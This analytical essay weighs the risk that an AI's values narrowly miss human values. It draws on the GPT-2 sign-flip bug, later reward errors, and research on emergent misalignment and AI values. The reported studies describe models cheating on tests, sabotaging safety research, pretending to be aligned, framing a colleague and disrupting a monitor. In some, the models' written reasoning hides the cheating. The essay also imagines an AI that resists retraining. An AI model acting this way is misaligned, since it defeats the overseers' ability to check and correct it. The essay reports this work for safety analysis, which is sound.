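The skeptics' point about resources can even support the opposite conclusion. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay describes an AI that tries to simulate enormous numbers of human lives but leaves out some detail to save computation. The resulting minds aren't quite human, and they might have mental disorders or be unable to cope with their strange surroundings. Their suffering is a side effect of using fewer resources for each mind, and preventing it would take more.

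A near-miss AI might also want to prevent suffering. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even though he could use the money, and the AI could similarly accept fewer minds in return for better lives. But it would do so only if it recognized that the minds were suffering, and in MisconfiguredMinds it believes they are happy.

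## Reversed objectives in real systems

A small version of SignFlip, which skeptics usually treat as a thought experiment, happened at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes how a bug led researchers to train a language model to write the text that people would rate worst.

### The GPT-2 incident

The researchers wanted GPT-2, a model that had learned to write by predicting text, to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. Paid labelers read four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly.

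A high score doesn't guarantee readable text. In a test with an automatic measure of cheerfulness, GPT-2 trained on the score alone wrote strings of words like "easily" and "instantly" with exclamation marks. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as GPT-2's writing moved away from what the original model would have written. The full training signal was *r* − *βK*, where *r* is the reward model's score, *K* measures how far the writing has moved, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty.

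Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, because with the whole signal reversed, GPT-2 would have maximized −*r* + *βK*, which rewards moving away from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The result is consistent with the penalty changing sign twice, once with the whole signal and once on its own, so that it still worked as intended. GPT-2 then maximized −*r* − *βK* and learned to write the lowest-rated text that still read naturally.

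Some invented scores show the difference:

| Text | Score (*r*) | Penalty (*βK*) | Intended signal | Whole signal flipped | Penalty flipped as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 3 | 1 | **2** | −2 | −4 |
| Offensive and fluent | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | **2** |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | **10** | −10 |

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a training run in which the objective was accidentally reversed. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers call the result "maximally bad output". They were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest letting any labeler stop the training, much as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

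A reversed objective can therefore arise without an unlikely coincidence or a precise description of human values. The reward model had learned from rough data, since two labelers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, when random choice would give 25%. It could still identify one kind of text as the worst because the instructions had singled it out. This supports Yudkowsky's advice to give every outcome that is "dead or worse" the same label.

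However, the output was "maximally bad" only according to a cheerfulness score. An AI would need a much better model of welfare to find the worst possible future. Where a system does have a good measure of harm, reversing it can work alarmingly well. In 2022, a company that made drug-discovery software deliberately set it to seek toxic molecules as a test. Within six hours, it had generated the design of one of the most potent known chemical weapons, along with many molecules predicted to be deadlier.

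Yudkowsky has suggested protecting against sign flips by combining the description of human values, V, with a strong aversion to some arbitrary and harmless thing, W. If the whole objective flipped, the AI would fill the universe with W instead of seeking the worst future by human standards. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that a flip in V alone would defeat this protection. The GPT-2 bug shows that an error can reverse one part of an objective and leave another part intact.

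### Would anyone notice in time?

In 2020, LessWrong users debated whether the same kind of bug could cause a catastrophe in a far more powerful AI. Skeptics mainly answered that someone would notice. They argued that a system that has to learn everything during training starts out weak, so if its objective is reversed, it will behave badly before it can stop anyone from turning it off.

One commenter put the chance that a system with a reversed objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million. They had made sign errors many times in their own work, and the system had just failed to learn. Their main reason for not going lower was that they distrusted very small probabilities. They thought that acting on a number chosen for that reason would be Pascal's mugging, in which people let a tiny chance of an enormous harm determine what they do.

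A second commenter later put their initial estimate at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. The detection argument persuaded them to lower it to about 1 in 30,000. They still thought that an important AI might learn faster than expected, or that gross negligence or an unlucky coincidence might keep the people in charge from noticing the error. The error had already happened once at a leading company, and the commenter doubted that extra care in future would reduce the odds by more than about a factor of ten.

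Both commenters expected people to catch the error in time, and they differed mainly over how much to allow for surprises. They also disagreed about what to do. The second thought prevention would take little effort, since an extra hour spent reading the code could have prevented the GPT-2 bug. The first replied that somebody would have to persuade the programmers to do this, and that raising such an unlikely danger might only convince them that worries about AI were crazy.

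The detection argument fits a broader view of AI progress. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, estimated a 90% chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention. He expected development to be fairly gradual and researchers to correct problems as they came up. By December 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Shah was leading AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He still expected people to see problems coming, though he saw some risk at the point when AIs first become powerful enough to take over. Wiblin objected that success with today's systems is weak evidence about superhuman ones.

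### A goal added to a capable system

The first commenter made one exception, for a system that developers make knowledgeable and very capable before inserting a goal written as code, which the system follows literally. A sign error in that code would take effect when the system was already dangerous. The commenter seriously doubted that anyone would build AI this way. They added that if someone did, sign errors would be a small part of a larger problem, since nobody knows how to write down the right goal. The second commenter had a similar worry, that training might skip the stage where an AI is misaligned but still weak.

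Someone asked whether a reversed AI could pretend to be well aligned until its developers released it. The first commenter thought this unlikely because the AI would need time to learn how to deceive people, but made the same exception for an AI that gained its abilities before its goal.

Modern training falls somewhere between these cases. Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text and apply rewards afterward, so a reversed reward would reach a system that was already capable. GPT-2 wrote fluent offensive text after the bug because it could already write fluent English. But rewards change a model's behavior gradually. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about two million samples, and a model that began by behaving well would get visibly worse along the way. Whether developers catch the error then depends less on the system being weak than on somebody watching.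 Computing power is expensive, so developers have a reason to keep training running overnight, when nobody may be watching.

A sign error could also occur after release. In an example from another LessWrong discussion, a programmer changes the meaning of a database setting but doesn't update every program that uses it, and a system that is still learning starts working against its target. Someone objected that developers careful enough to build an aligned AI would surely test for this. The reply was that many organizations have tests, careful staff and automatic checks, but each of these sometimes fails, and disasters happen when they all fail together.

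### Multiplying the odds

A skeptic can turn the detection argument into a calculation. For a reversed AI to cause a catastrophe, four things have to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the AI has an explicit representation of human values that an error could reverse, a 1% chance that an error then reverses it, a 0.1% chance that nobody notices in time, and a 10% chance that nobody can then stop the AI. The chance of all four is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 10^−7, or one in ten million.

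The calculation assumes that every project is equally careful. But a team that skips code review is more likely to introduce a sign error, and also more likely to miss it and to have no working off switch. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the project is careless in this way, and that each of the last three probabilities is then 30%:

| What has to happen | Careful project | Careless project |
|---|---|---|
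| The AI has an explicit representation of human values | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| An error reverses it | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Nobody notices in time | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Nobody can stop the AI | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All four | 0.0000001 | 0.0027 |

A 1% chance of carelessness adds 0.01 × 0.0027 = 2.7 × 10^−5 to the risk, or about 1 in 37,000. That is 270 times the skeptic's original figure, so nearly all the estimated risk now comes from the unlikely case of a careless project. The result is also close to the second commenter's 1 in 30,000.

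Averaging each probability over both kinds of project before multiplying would give an estimate roughly 50 times too low, because the failures tend to happen together. The average chances are about 1.3% for a sign error, about 0.4% for missing it, and about 10% for being unable to stop the AI. Multiplying these by the first 10% gives about 5 × 10^−7.

The combined estimate is well above Tomasik's crude threshold of one in a million for a sign flip, although the estimate for the careful project alone is well below it. If the other numbers stay the same, the chance of a careless project would have to be below about 1 in 3,000 to bring the total under the threshold. A skeptic who relies on multiplying probabilities therefore has to argue that even the most careless developer able to build such an AI would be fairly careful.

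The first factor is also debatable. GPT-2 had no explicit representation of human values, only a reward that the training code could reverse, and developers now train most leading models with some kind of reward. If any such reward counts, the 10% should be much higher. But reversing a reward for cheerful writing or correct code differs greatly from reversing a full description of what makes lives go well, so more of those errors would produce nonsense or outcomes far from human values.

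### Reward errors in deployed models

The reward errors that companies have since found in deployed models were less dramatic. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

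OpenAI's formal tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The rollout began on a Thursday. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

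This error resembles MisconfiguredMinds more than SignFlip. A thumbs-up was a proxy for helpfulness, but people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. The people who tried the update were therefore a poor check on it, because approval like theirs was part of the problem.

A far more trivial error took longer to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but this didn't seem alarming. The mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and researchers then found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality was favoring answers that mentioned these creatures. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after the first investigation.

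By then the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality, which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The rest appeared where the reward had never applied. This resembles emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it behave badly elsewhere, though the goblins were harmless. Model-written answers mentioning goblins had also entered later training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the goblins.

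One training error at Anthropic was invisible to users. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If rewards depend on this reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of revealing what it is doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, without anyone noticing. A separate, much smaller error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

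Redwood Research doesn't consider these incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work, since the company wasn't relying much on the reasoning for its safety claims. But the incidents weaken the detection argument in a way that the goblins don't, because the error affected one of the tools people would use to detect other errors.

These cases support the skeptics about SignFlip. The GPT-2 bug changed everything the model wrote and was obvious as soon as anyone looked. The sycophantic update changed the tone of many conversations and took about three days to recognize. The goblins were individually harmless and took months to trace, while the error at Anthropic persisted through the training of several models. A full reversal would be the easiest kind of error to see. A slightly wrong idea of happiness would be more like the later cases, so the detection argument is much weaker there.

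### Errors that nobody has caught

The number of known errors is only a minimum for the total. Suppose developers have caught four errors. They have probably missed none if their checks catch 99% of errors, but about four if their checks catch half. The four known cases are compatible with either catch rate, and companies can't publish accounts of errors they haven't found.

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that lab testing has limits and that "unknown unknowns" will inevitably appear once people use a model in every way they can think of. One example is calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for GPT-5.1 Thinking's habit of using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI later added a check for this behavior to its tests for new models, including those reported in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*.

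OpenAI has also tried to find such problems before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replaces the old model's last answer in past conversations with one written by the new model. Across about 1.3 million conversations from several releases, the researchers identified only one new kind of misalignment, calculator hacking, which the method would have found before release.

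OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a test with a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one example. This matters little for a reversed objective that affects every answer, but more for an error that affects only rare situations, such as requests to create a new kind of mind.

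Testers can sometimes look for an error in the training process instead of waiting for it to affect behavior. Redwood Research thinks an audit of 100 random samples of the reward function's inputs would probably have caught Anthropic's 8% error. The arithmetic supports this, since such an audit would miss an error that common only about once in 4,000 tries. But about 99% of the time, it would miss an error that affected one sample in 10,000, and the smaller error in Opus 4.6 was even rarer.

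All these checks become less reliable if a model can tell when people are testing it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified traditional tests as tests almost every time, but classified only about 5% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of simulated ones. Realistic simulations are therefore harder for a model to recognize, at least for now. The models had no reason to hide the errors described here, but a reversed AI that wanted to keep its goal would, so the speed with which people caught these errors is weak evidence of how quickly they would catch a concealed one.

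## What experiments on language models show

Experiments on language models can test two of the assumptions behind the fear of near misses, though nobody has tested a near miss on the scale people fear. SignFlip assumes that a small change can turn a helpful AI malicious, and MisconfiguredMinds assumes that an AI can value welfare and still get it badly wrong.

### Malice from narrow training

In the GPT-2 incident, a bug reversed the training signal. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model can start giving malicious answers without such a bug. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model's answers on subjects unrelated to programming then included malicious advice and arguments for enslaving humans. The study was the first report of emergent misalignment, and a journal version followed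 in 2026.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly malicious. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, for example, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers made the copies slightly more malicious than obviously wrong ones did.

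Training with rewards had the same effect as training on example answers. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice, and the model also became malicious. A reward is only a number, so it contains much less information than a full answer. The researchers infer that broad malice is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

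Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect in four smaller models that anyone can download. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times, and another model judged the answers. The models trained on bad medical, legal or security advice gave malicious but coherent answers 17% to 35% of the time. For models trained on good advice in the same fields, the figure was never above 0.4%, or one answer in 240. These are the results for medical advice in three of the models:

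| Model | After good advice | After bad advice | After bad advice, with one internal feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 27.5% | 1.3% |

These rates are high for such a small change in training, but a sign flip would affect every answer, and most of these models' answers were not malicious. Betley's questions also invite bad answers, for instance by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

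### Villains inside the model

The last column of the table comes from research on what changes inside a model when it turns malicious. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, the one they named "toxic persona" controlled malice most strongly. In ordinary text, it activates mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the malicious copies behave better. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

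Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, found something similar in 2025. They compared a model's internal activity when they instructed it to be evil with its activity when they instructed it to be kind, and called the direction of the difference a persona vector. Narrow training on bad data moved the model along this vector.

Vetter and colleagues then looked for the origin of these features. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature produced malicious answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after training on bad advice. In the three other models, features picked at random almost never had this effect. The harmful features responded most strongly to web pages about villains, domination and abuse. This suggests that the models had learned about malicious characters from ordinary text before they were trained on bad advice.

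A made-up example shows how a model like this could change so quickly. Suppose it treats each training answer as evidence about which character to play, and starts with a probability of 99.9% for a helpful assistant and 0.1% for a villain. The assistant would write insecure code in one of every 1,000 answers, and the villain would do so in half of its answers.

| Training answers so far | Probability of the villain |
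|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1 insecure | 33% |
| 2 insecure | 99.6% |
| 2 insecure, then 8 secure | 50% |
| 2 insecure, then 18 secure | 0.1% |

Real training adjusts a network gradually and takes far more examples. But the calculation shows why a villain that is very improbable at first can become more probable than the assistant once the training data fits the villain better. It also shows why good examples can reverse the change.

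The small-target argument is weaker if a model has been trained on text about villains, because the model has already learned to imitate a malicious character, and training it to behave badly in one narrow way can be enough to elicit that character.

Unlike those of the AI in SignFlip, the villain's values aren't the exact reverse of human values. Its character comes from fiction, sarcasm and online abuse, and the responses Wang and colleagues got from the toxic persona feature read like those of a comically evil character. According to Vetter and colleagues, most of the harmful features have the pursuit of power and control in common. An AI that pursued these would be extremely dangerous, but it wouldn't be trying to maximize suffering. Extinction or a dictatorship would be more likely, and whether the dictatorship would be worse than extinction depends on how it treated its subjects.

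### A rival explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a villainous character takes over the model. They measured how close 822 prompts were to the bad training examples, using the model's internal activity before the bad training began. The closer a prompt was to those examples, the more evil the model's answer became after training. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between a prompt's distance and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. When they only instructed a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference.

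The form of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate of malicious answers fell by about half on average. They also tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing the "misalignment direction" they had found in a model trained on insecure code, but this made the medical model more malicious.

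If they are right, emergent misalignment is a learned behavior that spreads to similar situations and weakens as situations become less like the training data. That would support the skeptics, because an AI with the goal of causing harm would pursue it wherever it could. But the two accounts are partly compatible. Vetter and colleagues could switch malice on and off with single features, which is hard to explain unless the model has some general representation of bad character. Training might strengthen that representation mainly in situations that resemble the training data.

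### Cheating that turns into something worse

Betley and OpenAI knowingly used bad data. A more realistic cause is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on the company's own coding tasks, some of which allowed cheating. They told the models about the tricks beforehand, either in the prompt or through training documents written for the purpose. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to be better aligned than they were.

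Researchers outside Anthropic couldn't repeat the experiment exactly because they didn't have its models or tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute built an open version, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using four models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. One trick available to the models was to end the program before the test could run. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same tasks with the tricks disabled.

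Two of their tests gave the models an opportunity to do harm. In one, a model working as a trading assistant learned that the firm would expand its role if one more human manager broke the rules, and it could invent a violation. In the other, it could interfere with plans for a system that would monitor it. These are some of the rates of bad behavior among models that had learned to cheat:

| Model and how it learned the tricks | Betley's questions | Disrupting the monitor | Framing a colleague |
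|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 18% | 4% |

One model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but gave malicious answers to only 2.5% of Betley's questions. A second run that differed only by chance gave 39% rather than 65%. Overall misalignment was clearly higher in Olmo 32B with documents than in its comparison model. The increase was less certain for Olmo 7B because its comparison model had also drifted toward misalignment. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model, barely changed in the prompted version.

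Such uneven results don't seem to reflect a stable goal. They don't seem to reflect cruelty either, since framing the colleague and disrupting the monitor would both benefit the AI. An AI that harms people for its own advantage fits the usual fears about wide misses better than it fits SignFlip.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, ran a similar experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with 103 coding problems whose tests contained errors, so an honest solution would fail. The five training runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment. But when the training prompt said that cheating counted as aligned behavior in this case, the model cheated and stayed about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. In terms of the made-up example, cheating is no longer evidence of a villain, because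 a helpful assistant would also cheat if its instructions allowed it.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model this attitude before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's answers then expressed this view and defended it in debates. But after the model learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models trained without the documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misbehavior that they were supposed to break.

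This result should worry anyone who hopes to prevent near misses by teaching an AI the right values and then asking what it believes, because the model learned to give the right answers but behaved worse. Jose and Stastny tested only one model, so the result might not apply to other models or to larger amounts of training. The evidence on inoculation prompting is also mixed, because Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in their models.

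Another team trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wider range of coding tasks without first describing any ways to cheat. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was about to. But the team found almost no broader misalignment, even when it told the models during training that cheating was evil. A commenter on the results said that several earlier attempts to produce the effect had failed and were never published. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

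### Reversing the change

A small amount of further training can reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become malicious after learning to write insecure code, and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of malicious answers fell to 0.1%. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%. The copy trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code, so the health advice had removed the general malice more thoroughly than the habit of writing insecure code.

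Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that such recoveries can be misleading. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. As few as 40 safe examples seemed to fix the model and make it resist the next round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and bad training could make the model behave maliciously again. This result doesn't show that OpenAI's repair failed, but it does mean that 120 examples may not be enough.

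The researchers also made these repairs under ideal conditions. They knew that something was wrong, had full control of the model and met no resistance. An AI powerful enough to cause a near miss might not let anyone retrain it.

### Malice that the tests miss

Eight questions are enough to reveal open malice, which supports the skeptics' view that people would catch a reversed AI early. But misbehavior can take forms that the usual questions don't detect. Wang and colleagues tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Both scored 0% on the main test for malice, but in other tests they were more likely to claim results from tools they didn't have and to remove safety checks.

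Examining a model's internal activity can give earlier warning than examining its answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active once 5% of the data was bad, but malicious answers appeared only once the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Reading a model's reasoning is less dependable. Golechha and colleagues used the same kind of penalty that had kept GPT-2's writing natural, but some models still learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

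### The value of a life

The AI in MisconfiguredMinds misjudges welfare but is not malicious. In the closest experiments, researchers ask models to choose between outcomes that affect different people, and infer from the choices how much weight the models give each person.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 models choose between two briefly described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers calculated a score for each outcome from many such choices. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest chose A over B, B over C and C over A less than 1% of the time.

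The researchers then varied the number of lives at stake and the country the people came from. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same method ranked GPT-4o's own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may deny valuing one nationality above another.

A slight preference between countries can produce a large exchange rate if a model's scores depend little on the number of lives saved. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the score for saving *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *a* measures how much the number of lives matters and *b* depends on the country. If two countries have the same *a* and their values of *b* differ by *d*, the exchange rate between them is e^(*d*/*a*). When *d* is 0.23, one life in the favored country is worth about 1.3 lives in the other if *a* is 1, and about 10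 if *a* is 0.1.

GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions also became much weaker when a critic on LessWrong reworded the question. Mazeika pointed out in the discussion that the original exchange rates were nearly identical each time the team ran the experiment. That rules out random noise, but a badly worded question can give the same misleading result every time. One of the researchers also agreed that models have no single set of values that applies in every context, and reported that exchange rates move much closer to one when models reason before they choose.

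Later work disagrees about how consistent these preferences are. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the results of Mazeika and colleagues held up when the questions appeared in seven other languages or with different capitalization, but finds that the context in which a model is deployed changes its preferences. Ajayi and Chowdhury (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the details of the choices and found significant inconsistency even in the most capable models, though less when the models reasoned first. Mikaelson and Shiller (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, offered eight models trade-offs that affected the models themselves, such as deletion or less computing power. Of the 48 combinations of model and topic, only 5 showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no sign of a trade-off.

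Skeptics can argue from this that today's models don't have stable values that could be slightly wrong. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but it may not hold for future systems. An AI able to carry out a plan to fill the universe with happy minds would need to be much more consistent than GPT-4o.

If such an AI did have lopsided weights, the result would not necessarily be worse than extinction. GPT-4o's choices gave every life a positive value, though the values were unequal. Unequal weights become dangerous when helping one group means harming another. Suppose an AI gives some minds a tenth of their proper weight, and all minds start with a welfare of zero. A plan would raise one fully weighted mind to +1 and lower nine underweighted minds to −1. The AI values this plan at 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 and carries it out, although total welfare falls to −8. It would have no reason to do this if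 it could help the first mind just as much without harming the others, so the optimistic argument from abundance still has some force.

### Regard for animals

Animals are a useful test because they can't argue their own case and people disagree about how much they matter, both of which could also be true of future digital minds. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) uses 1,003 statements that express disregard for animals, more than half about animals raised for meat. Models have to decide whether each statement discriminates against animals and whether it is morally wrong. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) reports that leading models recognized the discrimination but rarely condemned it.

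This is closer to Gloor's worry about neglected minds than to MisconfiguredMinds. The models identified a statement as disregarding animals but treated it as acceptable, as many people would. They did not mistake suffering for happiness, so there is no false belief to correct, and the instability argument gives little reassurance here.

As *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* points out, tests like this measure what models write, which may differ from what they do when they have tools. A driving simulation tested their actions. Nine models made 7,201 decisions about whether to avoid obstacles when doing so had a downside. All of them steered around rocks, so they were able to avoid collisions, but the share of animals they ran over ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. The models hit wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests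 that they avoided farm animals partly because the animals were somebody's property.

The best results in that simulation are encouraging because they show that a model can take an animal's interests into account without a person arguing for them. But when the researchers removed the references to moral behavior from the prompt, the models ran over the animals almost every time.

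## Do suffering-focused writers overweight unlikely failures?

No experiment on today's models gives the probability of a worse-than-extinction near miss, so estimates rely on judgment. Many of the people who have thought hardest about these outcomes hold suffering-focused views, and skeptics suspect that this distorts their judgment. These writers may think the outcomes are likelier than the evidence supports, or they may give a small probability too much weight in their recommendations. A writer could make either mistake without the other. For example, someone who puts the chance of a sign flip at one in a million might be about right and still give that chance too much weight when deciding what to recommend.

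### What the published estimates describe

Few writers have published probability estimates. When a reader asked Gloor whether anyone had given even rough probabilities for the bad futures he had written about, he said he knew of no principled attempt. He also doubted that estimates would settle much. He said that people with strongly suffering-focused views will act on very low probabilities, while those who value happiness as highly as preventing suffering need much higher ones.

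*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a forum post by someone who considers s-risks from AI the top priority of our time, gives a guess of 0.1% to 10% for the chance of an s-risk between now and shortly after superintelligent AI arrives. The author starts with a 90% chance that several AIs will become powerful at around the same time. The author thinks an s-risk is 1% to 10% as likely as that, because one failure to cooperate could start a war. Multiplying the two gives 0.9% to 9%, and the author's range extends lower. Most of this probability comes from conflict between AIs, not from near misses.

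Other writers only compare the likelihood of s-risks with that of extinction. In the talk *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, Daniel argues that s-risks are "at least not much more unlikely" than extinction from superintelligent AI. DiGiovanni, in a guide published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, says the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, and gives the lack of direct evidence for s-risks as one reason to expect them to be very improbable. Both could be right, because Daniel is talking about all s-risks and DiGiovanni about the most extreme ones.

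| Event | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An s-risk from AI, mostly through conflict | *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* | 0.1% to 10% |
| An s-risk of any kind | Daniel | Not much less likely than extinction from superintelligent AI |
| The worst s-risks, from any cause | DiGiovanni | Much less likely than extinction |
| A catastrophe caused by a sign flip | Two LessWrong commenters | About 1 in 30,000; under 1 in a million |

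Only the last row describes a near miss, and that kind is the easiest to detect. The other rows include futures that most people would prefer to extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives an example in which only one being in ten billion is unhappy.

Gloor and his colleagues have also changed their definition of s-risk, and now count suffering only if it is large compared with the suffering they already expect in the future. They made the change partly because the old wording could cover a galaxy-wide utopia where people still got headaches, which readers found off-putting. Estimates of "s-risk" from different years may therefore describe different events.

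Turning an overall s-risk estimate into the odds of a near miss worse than extinction takes at least two more steps. Suppose the chance of an s-risk is 1%, near misses cause a tenth of s-risks, and a fifth of those near misses end worse than extinction. The chance of such a near miss is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The two shares are invented, but in this example a reader who took the 1% as the answer would overestimate the chance by a factor of 50.

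### Why the estimates may be too high

Gloor has said that he and others began this research with a class of outcomes that would be overwhelmingly bad by their own values, and then asked whether anything like that might happen. Researchers who want to do good usually start with a known problem and look for ways to fix it. Gloor admitted in 2023 that his group's approach invites confirmation bias, because people who search for ways a disaster could happen are likely to find some.

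He also mentioned the winner's curse. When people rank a set of rough estimates, the highest one usually ranks first partly because of error. Suppose a researcher examines 20 ways the future could go badly. Each has a true chance of 0.1%, and the researcher typically misjudges each by a factor of ten in one direction or the other. The highest estimate will usually be about 70 times too high, so the researcher will concentrate on a danger that seems to have a 7% chance of happening.

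Vivid stories can also make unlikely failures seem more probable than they are. Daniel's talk opens with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a digital copy of a woman spends months alone while only seconds pass for the man in charge of her. He immediately says that this particular scenario is quite unlikely. But people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it, and the details that make a story easier to picture also make it less probable. Negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad possibilities than to good ones, also tends to raise people's estimates of these risks.

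Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, describes how abstract reasoning about the far future can produce a plausible story, and how people then treat each plausible assumption in it as certain. For MisconfiguredMinds to end worse than extinction, an AI has to gain control, want to create minds, misjudge their welfare badly enough to make most of their lives bad, fail to discover the mistake, and escape correction by anyone else. Many people would call a step "plausible" whether it had a 70% or a 30% chance given the steps before it. The whole story has a 17% chance if all five steps are at 70%, but only a 0.2% chance if they are all at 30%.

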